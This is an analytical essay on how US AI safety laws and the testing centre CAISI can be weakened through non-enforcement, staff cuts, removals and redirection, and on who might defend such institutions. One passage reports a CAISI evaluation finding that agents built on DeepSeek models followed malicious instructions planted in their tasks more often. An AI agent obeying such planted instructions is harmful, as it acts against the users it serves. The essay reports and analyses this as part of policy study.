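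Capability is closest to what most of these laws aim to regulate, but whoever designs the tests effectively decides who is covered. Under Trump's June 2026 order, that is the director of the NSA. Developers also cannot be sure of a model's capabilities until they have trained it, so a capability test works poorly for duties that should begin before then. The EU Act therefore uses both compute and capability. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, so people outside the Commission can raise the question even when officials would prefer not to.

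## How an enacted law is emptied: non-enforcement, understaffing and vacancies

Even a law with a well-designed threshold depends on officials to enforce it. A president who dislikes the law but lacks the votes to repeal it can appoint people who will use the agency's own powers to undermine it. *Administrative Sabotage* (Noll 2022) names this practice and defines it as an agency's deliberate attempt to kill or nullify a programme it administers.

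Noll's main example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In late 2017, Trump made Mick Mulvaney, who had once sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau, its acting director. Mulvaney requested no money for its operations, as Vought would in 2025. He installed "policy associate directors" to shadow managers protected by civil service law, and he rescinded or delayed rules on payday loans, overdraft fees and student loans. The bureau also backed a lawsuit to have the Supreme Court strike down the part of the statute that had created it. Noll considers sabotage more permanent than ordinary bad administration, but the bureau's statute survived and the bureau became an active regulator again under Biden.

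### Sabotage, poor management and discretion

Sabotage differs from poor management in its purpose. An AI testing office that loses its engineers because it pays too little is badly run. An office with twenty inspectors that investigates only the most dangerous models is using lawful discretion, since no agency can pursue every violation. A director who drives the engineers out or ignores the dangerous models in order to make the programme fail is sabotaging it.

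All three can look the same from outside, as fewer cases and later reports. Mulvaney had told a House hearing that he did not like the bureau's existence, but most officials are more careful about what they say. Noll adds that judges often hold back because they fear intruding on another branch, even where an agency's conduct conflicts with the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed."

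Noll expects sabotage particularly from conservative administrations. But he attributes it to two conditions that would tempt any president who opposes an inherited programme. Congress rarely repeals laws, and it has given agencies wide powers.

### Non-enforcement and missed duties

An agency head can stop enforcing a law without announcing it. In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the FDA refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal, because an agency has to decide how to use its limited resources.

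The presumption does not apply when a statute tells the agency when to act. For example, a 1959 law requires the Labor Secretary to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue if he finds probable cause. The Court had allowed judges to review a refusal to sue under that law. It left open whether judges could intervene if an agency abandoned its statutory duties altogether, but plaintiffs have rarely won on that ground.

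Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Department fine developers who conceal safety test results, but a new secretary opens no cases. A researcher who suspects concealment probably can't make the department investigate. If the statute instead provides that the secretary "shall investigate" any sworn complaint from a developer's employee within 90 days, the employee can ask a court to enforce that duty.

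In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for failing to stop off-road vehicles from damaging land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The statute barred the bureau from impairing the land's suitability for that status. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges can order an agency to take a discrete action that the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it pursues a broad goal.

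A duty to "monitor the safety of frontier models" would be almost impossible to enforce. A court could enforce a duty to publish a test report on each covered model within 60 days, but it could not dictate the findings, and a hostile agency might comply with a two-page report. The court would also probably allow more time if the agency lacked staff.

### Staff cuts at two statutory bodies

Staff cuts can hamper all of an agency's work at once. In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs. A district judge blocked the plans, but the Supreme Court let them proceed in July (Emerson, 2025, *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State*). The Court did not rule on whether any particular agency's cuts were lawful.

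The US Agency for International Development (USAID) began under an executive order in 1961, and Congress wrote it into statute as a separate body in 1998. It had more than 10,000 staff at the start of 2025. The administration put most of them on leave in February and had cancelled about 83 percent of the agency's programmes by March. It then announced that it would eliminate every position not required by statute. On 1 July, the State Department took over the remaining aid programmes.

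In March 2025, a federal judge found that closing USAID without Congress was probably unconstitutional and ordered a partial halt, but an appeals court suspended the order ten days later. Another judge dismissed a case brought by staff unions, ruling that federal law sends employment disputes to specialist boards. The main board for such appeals could not issue final decisions for much of that year because it had too few members after Trump dismissed one.

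The Department of Education, which Congress created in 1979, kept more of its capacity. It had about 4,130 staff in January 2025 and about 2,180 after that spring's layoffs and voluntary departures. Trump also ordered its secretary to prepare for closure as far as the law allowed. In May, a judge in Massachusetts found that the department could no longer perform its statutory duties and ordered it to reinstate staff. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 14 July without giving reasons, and three justices dissented. The department then began transferring programmes to other departments through agreements with them. Congress still gave it about $79 billion for fiscal 2026.

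The statutes for the Department of Education and USAID preserved both agencies' legal existence but didn't guarantee their staff. USAID's 1998 statute didn't specify how many people the agency should employ. Education may have kept more people because many of the laws it administers specify who must receive money and how much, so somebody has to calculate and send the payments.

The consumer bureau's case also shows why specific duties matter. In April 2025, an appeals court suspended much of an order that had protected the bureau, relying partly on the government's assurance that it would stay open and perform its "legally required functions," according to Emerson. Such a promise is harder to keep with few staff when the law lists many specific duties. For CAISI, a statute that required tests of particular models by particular dates would justify more staff than one that merely established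 a centre.

### Empty seats and lost quorums

A president can stop a board's work with far fewer dismissals. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance. The Senate confirms its five members, who serve staggered six-year terms.

On 21 January 2025, a White House official emailed Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Three Democrats lost their seats, leaving one Republican, too few for a quorum. The Board could no longer adopt reports or open new reviews as a body.

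Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, alleging that the dismissals were meant only to deny the Board a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public. In May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. He wrote that ruling otherwise would make members "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling that summer because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power to remove members.

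Until 2007, the statute said that members served at the president's pleasure. Congress then deleted that phrase and moved the Board out of the president's executive office, but it did not add any limit on removal. A lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten told the appeals court in November 2026 that these changes showed Congress wanted the Board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). But Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, had argued that courts should not give an agency any protection that Congress left out of its statute.

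A court victory would come too late for Felten, because his term expired in January 2025 and the law allowed him to stay for at most another year while the Senate considered a successor. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. A president can therefore lose such a case and still keep a board inactive for most of his time in office.

A board that acts without a quorum risks having its decisions invalidated. The National Labor Relations Board decided nearly 600 cases with only two members between 2008 and 2010, and the Supreme Court then held that it had needed at least three. A board can also lose all its members. *NCUA Board Left Sitting Empty As Trump Pick Waits In Wings* (Hill, 2026) reports that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, had no board members for more than a week in August 2026. The Senate had confirmed Trump's choice for a seat, but the appointee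 had not yet taken office.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Commissioners' fixed terms depended on removal protection, which allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for causes such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Congress gave it to many other commissions.

In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution places executive power in one president, who can answer for subordinates only if he can remove them. The majority said the FTC exercises executive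 power when it writes binding rules, decides cases internally and sues companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution has no general provision on removal and that early Americans disagreed about it.

Members of more than two dozen other commissions have similar protection from removal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove them at will. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. It did not settle whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by department heads.

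Under the ruling, Congress may still be able to protect a body from the president if that body exercises no executive power. An AI board that only investigated incidents and published its findings might qualify, but one that could block a model's release almost certainly would not. Congress would therefore struggle to give the same AI body both strong powers and protection from the president.

Fixed terms remain lawful, but a seven-year term now mainly determines when a commissioner needs reappointment. Party-balance rules have also lost much of their value. They usually limit how many members may belong to one party, without requiring anyone to fill the remaining seats. After the dismissals, the FTC had two Republicans and no Democrats, which still satisfied its limit of three members from one party (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). Lewis estimated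 that agencies with these features lasted longer, but the estimates cover 1946 to 1997, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law, so they probably overstate the benefit for a new agency.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a quorum or more than a bare majority for a commission to act. If the opposing party holds some seats, its members could stop the president's appointees from weakening a rule. But a president who wants the commission to do nothing could dismiss those members and leave it without a quorum. Such requirements protect existing policy better than they protect ongoing work, such as testing each new model. An AI safety body would be better protected if its permanent staff could begin tests and publish results without a vote, and the board could stop them only by majority vote.

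### Designs that resist emptying

Noll recommends that Congress restrict who may run a programme, delegate less discretion, and divide the work among several bodies. Dividing the work protects a programme only if each body can act alone. If the Commerce Department must define which models the law covers before the NSA can test any, either agency can stop the programme.

Congress can also let people outside government enforce the law. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, as well as the EPA when it fails to perform a mandatory duty. Plaintiffs in federal court must show that they have suffered or face a concrete injury, which is easier for someone breathing polluted air than for someone worried about a model's failed safety test. An AI statute could give the right to sue to people with a clearer injury, such as employees who were fired for reporting a danger or companies whose systems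 were attacked by an AI agent.

Minimum staffing rules address layoffs more directly. According to MeriTalk, Senate appropriators proposed in November 2026 that CISA keep at least ten regional offices and a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for each state or territory. They put these figures in an explanatory statement, which is weaker than statutory text. A statutory minimum can fail even when an administration wants to meet it. Congress required the Border Patrol to maintain at least 21,370 agents for several years in the 2010s, but the agency fell short because it could not recruit and keep enough people.

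Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can document the damage, but the same president can dismiss them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. In February, he dismissed USAID's inspector general, a day after that office warned that the staff cuts had weakened oversight of $8.2 billion in unspent aid.

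### What happens when the government misses a deadline

A statute can also specify what happens if an agency does not act. Under the American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of November 2026, a developer could deploy a model if the NSA had not finished reviewing it by a deadline of at most 60 days. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Substantial modifications would require a new review.

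Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and each review takes one team the full 60 days. A team can complete about six reviews a year, so the NSA needs four teams. A new administration then cuts them to two:

| Default in the statute | Result after one year | Who gains from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developer may deploy | 12 models enter use without a finished review | Developers that want to avoid review |
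| Developer must wait | 12 models are still waiting | Rivals whose models are already on sale |

Under the bill's default, the administration could exempt half the models without breaking the law. Developers would have little reason to complain, and the public might not know which reviews the NSA had missed. If developers had to wait for the reviews, they would have a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers.

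Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Starting in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries, and in 1962 Congress reversed the 1938 default by requiring the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale. Long waits followed, and in 1992 drug companies accepted fees that paid for more reviewers.

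The bill's default has the advantage of preventing officials from blocking a company they dislike by never finishing a review. Requiring developers to wait would give a president that power, and if delays became long enough, developers might lobby to abolish the reviews instead of paying for more staff. A compromise would let a developer go ahead after a missed deadline only if an approved outside laboratory had tested the model. Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, so outside testing would work better as a fallback than as the main system.

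The bill also directs the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models. If reviews cannot begin without those regulations, a hostile secretary could delay the reviews indefinitely by not issuing them. Congress dealt with a similar risk in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which banned the disposal of certain untreated wastes on land if the EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. This gave waste producers a reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA met most of the deadlines. An AI statute could likewise include a definition of covered models that applies until the Commerce Department issues its own.

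## Layering, drift and conversion: how an institution's purpose changes

Officials who inherit an institution they dislike may find it more useful to redirect it than to empty it. The US AI Safety Institute kept testing models after the Commerce Department changed the institute's name and stated purpose in 2025. Political scientists who study gradual change have tried to predict when an institution's opponents will redirect it and when they will try something else.

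### Five kinds of gradual change

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set out the main categories in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a collection of studies of rich economies. Many scholars then assumed that institutions stay much the same until a crisis forces abrupt change. Streeck and Thelen argued that small steps can transform an institution without a crisis, partly because no rule settles every case and people have to interpret it. They described five processes:

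- Displacement: rival rules, often ones that used to be marginal, gradually take over.
- Layering: new rules or bodies on top of old ones change how the old ones work.
- Drift: a rule goes out of date because nobody updates it, as with the 180-day rule for email.
- Conversion: people in charge turn an existing rule or body to a new purpose while its legal form stays largely the same.
- Exhaustion: an institution slowly breaks down.

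Jacob Hacker had developed the idea of drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He argued that some scholars thought the American welfare state had survived, because conservatives had repealed few major social programmes, only because they studied the programmes and ignored the risks that people faced. Most working-age Americans got health insurance through an employer, which tax law encouraged but did not require. As costs rose, employers dropped coverage or made workers pay more. Opponents of public insurance only had to block attempts to fill the gap, as they did with President Clinton's plan in 1994. Hacker therefore treats drift as a political choice when people know a rule is out of date and someone blocks them from updating it.

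James Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, left out exhaustion and tried to predict which type of change will occur. They based their predictions on whether an institution's defenders can block changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing its rules.

| | Little discretion | Wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto points | Layering | Drift |
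| Weak veto points | Displacement | Conversion |

Defenders with strong vetoes can protect the old rules, but they find it harder to stop additions or to make anyone keep the rules up to date.

The US Social Security pension belongs in the top left cell because its defenders are strong and officials have little discretion. In 1981 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to oppose President Reagan's proposed cuts to early-retirement benefits, and a formula in the statute sets each pension. Mahoney and Thelen would expect layering here. Congress added tax-favoured private accounts alongside the pension in the 1970s, then opened one kind to all workers in 1981. Two years later Stuart Butler and Peter Germanis, analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed expanding these accounts to build support for privatizing Social Security. The accounts grew enormously, but the pension survived. President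 George W. Bush's 2005 plan to divert some payroll taxes into private accounts never reached a vote in either chamber.

Other conditions would have favoured other tactics. Chile's military government faced no legislature that could stop it, and in 1981 it began replacing the public pension with private accounts, an example of displacement. If American law had let officials decide who needed a pension, and the pension's defenders had been weak, a hostile administration could have converted it into relief for the very poor. Stronger defenders might have prevented that, but officials could still have let payments fall behind prices.

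### Where the predictions conflict

Hacker's article contains a table similar to Mahoney and Thelen's, but he expects drift where a law is hard to amend and officials have little room to reinterpret it, while they expect layering. Both have happened with the federal minimum wage. It has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, no official may raise it, and inflation has removed about a third of its value. Many states have added higher minimums of their own. Drift and layering could also affect a compute threshold fixed by statute.

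The tables also differ on laws that are hard to repeal but leave officials wide discretion. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift, and Hacker expects conversion. A statute that established CAISI and gave it broad duties would be such a law. Hacker's prediction seems more likely there, because members of Congress could block a bill to abolish the centre but would have no vote on what the Commerce Secretary told it to test.

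Strong veto points thus leave opponents of an AI statute with two main options, which are to let it age (drift) or to build something beside it (layering). If the statute gives officials wide discretion, opponents can also turn the institution to a different purpose (conversion). Congress could reduce the risk of conversion by writing the centre's purpose into law, for example to test models for dangers to the public and publish the results, while leaving the choice of tests open. Detailed instructions about the tests would constrain a hostile secretary further but, like a fixed compute threshold, would be prone to drift. To limit layering, Congress could require any other agency that tests frontier models to share its results with the centre.

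### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It set up the institute inside NIST under existing powers, so no statute defined the institute's purpose. Its planned work included standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, became director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, joined that spring as head of AI safety.

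In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In November it also set up the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts from several agencies to test models for national security risks.

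Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Lutnick announced the new name in June and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign models as well as American ones. CAISI would also be industry's main contact in government and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

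In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The institute had published research on the same kind of attack in January 2025, before the change of president. The centre was using similar technical skills, but now partly to help American companies compete.

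On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

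The centre had meanwhile taken on work for federal buyers of AI. In March, it agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies measure how well AI tools perform before and after adopting them (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). The same month, it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test models while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

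### What changed and what stayed

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took a description of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, and Christiano was still head of AI safety in July.

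| | Under Biden | From June 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
| Task | Model testing, safety guidance and standards for authenticating AI content | Testing for security risks, comparison with foreign models, contact with industry | Testing for security risks and help for federal buyers |
| Staff | Kelly as director, with a new technical team | New leaders, with some of the technical team still in place | NIST's head as acting director; three senior officials due to move to the White House |
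| Published work | Draft guidance and joint tests of American models | Reports comparing Chinese models with American ones | Guidance on AI agents in October, but no model assessments since June |

Name changes are the least informative evidence of a change in purpose. NIST's web page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026, a day after Trump's order on terminology, but it still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, it said existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, according to The Vanguard USA.

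A new legal definition would matter more. Trump's order keeps the statutory definition of AI for now, but Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to adopt. If Congress chose a narrower definition and applied it to existing laws, those laws would cover less even if the rest of their text stayed the same.

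The centre's history between 2023 and early 2026 is a fairly clear case of partial conversion. The Commerce Secretary could change its purpose alone, and no statute limited what he could tell it to do. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion under these conditions. But much of the national security testing that began under Biden continued. The bigger changes were that the centre began comparing American models with foreign ones and opposing foreign regulation, and that it studied a narrower range of harms.

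NIST's consortium of outside organizations changed in a similar way in May 2026. Its new aims include promoting American AI systems, but one of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. FedScoop reported that existing members did not have to reapply but would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST could therefore keep the network the Biden administration had assembled and use it for a different programme.

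### New bodies around the centre

Streeck and Thelen argue that layering can undermine an old institution when the new one grows faster and draws support away from it. For CAISI, signs of this would include a newer body taking over its decisions, staff or contacts with companies. Three additions in 2026 could have had this effect.

The earliest was the testing role that Trump gave the NSA in June. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it was extremely good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. As an intelligence agency with expertise in hacking, the NSA was a natural choice to assess that danger. The order in the Federal Register does not name CAISI. The agencies designing the tests must consult Commerce, but no Commerce official is among those the NSA's director must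 consult before designating a model.

The NSA has therefore taken over one important decision from CAISI, but perhaps not the testing. The order covers models' hacking abilities, so it doesn't cover CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks. CNA reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, though the framework is secret and the size of that role is unclear.

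Events that summer suggest CAISI had little influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before export controls took the model offline, but that its evaluations mattered little to the decision. In technical documents published with their new models, Anthropic and OpenAI credited Britain's institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that nobody made public.

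Trump and technology executives announced the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to keep their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

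Auditors could make CAISI less important if companies came to rely on their verdicts, or more important if it had to check the auditors' work. The draft Great American AI Act would have had the centre license and oversee auditing organizations. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor companies' compliance with the accord, so there was no good evidence of the accord's effect on CAISI.

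The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, overlaps with CAISI more directly. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, although Lutnick had made CAISI the companies' main contact. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, so none of the four is from Commerce. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, which gives companies a good reason to take important matters to them rather than to CAISI.

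The Force could still create demand for CAISI's expertise. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. It is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better under existing law. CAISI's testers could supply technical evidence for both tasks.

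The planned move of three senior officials to the White House is better evidence that the centre is weakening as a separate body. The administration presents the move as support, and a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown it was needed. The officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Neither is among the four leaders Trump named for the Force. The centre would lose some of its leadership, although a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund has added about $5 million a year to its budget.

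### Predicting change or labelling it

The main criticism of the theory is that its categories are easier to apply after a change than before it. In *A Short History of Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, Jeroen van der Heijden (2010) asked whether Mahoney and Thelen's work offers any new explanations. A label such as conversion can describe almost any change of purpose without explaining why it happened when it did.

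CAISI illustrates the difficulty. In hindsight, one can describe the 2025 change of mission as conversion, the NSA's role as layering, and the end of the published assessments as hollowing out. But the two conditions in Mahoney and Thelen's table were the same in 2025 and 2026, since the secretary could still redirect the centre on his own and no statute restricted him. From those conditions, one would have predicted more conversion in 2026. The work for federal buyers fits that prediction, but many of the most important changes came from new bodies outside the centre.

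Defenders of the theory can reply that the conditions are at least observable in advance, so its predictions can be proved wrong. Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston (2014), in *From Metaphors to Measures*, argue that researchers also need observable signs of each type of change. To identify drift, for instance, they could look for a proposed update and the people who blocked it, as Hacker did with health insurance. Even if the theory's predictions are inaccurate, its categories are useful because they draw attention to changes that a count of repealed laws would miss.

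Congress would allow a fairer test if it wrote the centre into law in 2027 with broad duties. Mahoney and Thelen would then expect drift, with the centre perhaps running much the same tests in 2030 on very different AI systems. Hacker would expect a new secretary to give it different work under the same wording. A researcher who recorded the centre's tasks, tests and publications when the law took effect could later tell which prediction was right.

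## Who would defend an AI safety institution

A statute would not stop a later Commerce Secretary from redirecting CAISI or letting it shrink. Someone outside the department would have to object, and would need a good reason to spend money or political favours doing so. Research on policy feedback examines how policies give people such reasons.

### How a policy creates supporters

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes two ways policies shape later politics. They give groups resources and incentives, and they change what people believe about their interests and about who is responsible for what happens to them. After the American Civil War, for example, pensions gave veterans a reason to organize and demand larger ones. In Sweden, the government let unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join, and the unions grew.

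Beliefs matter because voters respond to a policy only if they notice a result and can trace it to a government decision, two conditions that Pierson takes from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. A steelmaker can see what a tariff adds to its profits, but shoppers who dislike high prices rarely blame trade policy for them.

Pensioners who receive Social Security notice the monthly payment and know it comes from the government. Since 1939, workers' contributions have paid the pensions of people already retired, and those workers expect the next generation to pay for theirs. Replacing the system with private accounts would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson argues that this prevented President Reagan from privatizing the system on a large scale. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain could move much further towards private pensions because the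 country's earnings-related scheme was too new to have created as large a problem.

Pierson also warned that persuasive examples are easy to find, and that nobody had established how often such feedback occurs.

### Reforms that lost their support

Passing a law does not by itself start this process. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, give the example of the Tax Reform Act of 1986. The Act removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, which helped many taxpayers a little. Companies that had lost tax breaks still had lobbyists and wanted the breaks back. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the Act passed, then pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

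Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around large hub airports. Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms destroy the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and change the politics around it. Airlines that had invested in new networks had little desire to go back, and the agency that would have run the old system no longer existed.

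The reforms in that book mostly served the general public and had no powerful group behind them (Kelman 2008, *How to sustain reforms*). AI safety rules are likely to start in the same position.

A policy can also mobilize its opponents, an effect known as negative feedback. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills and charged better-off pensioners up to $800 a year to help pay for it. Many of them already had similar cover from a former employer, so they saw a new charge with no new benefit. Their protests persuaded Congress to repeal most of the law in 1989.

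Regulation can have the same effect on companies. Pierson cites David Vogel's finding that the regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which made executives more aware of their common interests. They formed or revived cross-industry organizations, such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

One law can produce both kinds of feedback. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) uses the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to argue that analysts should look for both when they design a policy. Millions of people had gained health insurance under the Act by 2017, when the Senate narrowly rejected a bill to repeal parts of it. Five months later, Congress cut the Act's penalty for being uninsured to zero. The people who paid the penalty had good reason to resent it, and few others had a reason to defend it.

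### Avoided harm and concentrated costs

Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model could help someone shut down a city's water supply, and the developer fixes the problem. The benefit is spread over everyone who might have lost water, and they don't notice it or trace it to CAISI because their water never stopped. The developer, however, knows exactly what the delay cost. The heaviest duties in California's and New York's laws fall on a few rich developers, which can easily afford lobbyists. On Vogel's account, covering so few companies should at least give other businesses less reason to join the opposition.

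An accident could make the danger visible, but it might not help the institution. NASA's supporters hoped that crewed shuttle flights would strengthen public support for the space programme, but the Challenger disaster of 1986 badly damaged the agency's reputation. If a model caused a disaster shortly after CAISI tested it, people might blame CAISI for missing the danger.

### Companies that asked Congress for an institute

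The AI Safety Institute nevertheless had many organized supporters in 2024. In April, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). In July, more than 45 organizations asked Congress to give the institute a statutory basis (Gastfriend, 2024). In October, the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent a second letter with 66 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ITI and ARI, 2024).

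The October signatories argued that a statute would give NIST's role "much needed certainty" and that, without one, other countries might write the rules for AI. In July, they had stressed voluntary standards that would make AI less risky to adopt. The Federation of American Scientists quotes their argument that a statute would ensure companies "continue to have a voice" in developing those standards.

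Congress passed neither of the bills the signatories supported. Signing a letter takes little effort, and they had asked for an institute that would test models and support voluntary standards. Such an institute gives frontier developers skilled outside testers, and perhaps an argument that stricter rules are unnecessary. The developers would probably withdraw their support if the institute could block a model's release.

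OpenAI and SV Angel, a venture capital firm founded by Ron Conway, signed both letters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light federal regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Conway was the network's only named Democratic donor. Supporters can consistently want a government testing laboratory and oppose mandatory rules, but their opposition to such rules limits how far CAISI can count on them.

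Smaller AI companies such as Cohere and Clarifai also signed both letters. They gain tests and standards that they could not afford to develop alone, and a revenue threshold would exempt them from the heaviest duties. They would have a reason to withdraw their support if large customers began to demand expensive proof of compliance.

The 2026 bills divided some of the institute's supporters. FedScoop names three backers of the Future of AI Innovation Act: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the first two opposed the draft Great American AI Act in June because it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption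 a "generational mistake", and his group advertised against it in Lori Trahan's home state. The draft would also have codified CAISI and authorized ten times its budget, which both groups were apparently willing to forgo to protect state laws.

### Agencies, experts and unions

Federal security agencies get technical help from CAISI, but the law restricts their lobbying of Congress. They show their support mainly through joint work, such as the TRAINS Taskforce and the October 2026 guidance on AI agents. They would need CAISI less if they built their own testing teams, and the June order gave the NSA a reason to do so. Some of their contractors can speak more freely, and Lockheed Martin and Palantir signed the October 2024 letter.

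People who write technical standards gain influence over federal guidance. The FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for measuring cyber risk, signed both letters. If CAISI closed, these experts could continue their work through private standards bodies, so they may not fight very hard to keep it open.

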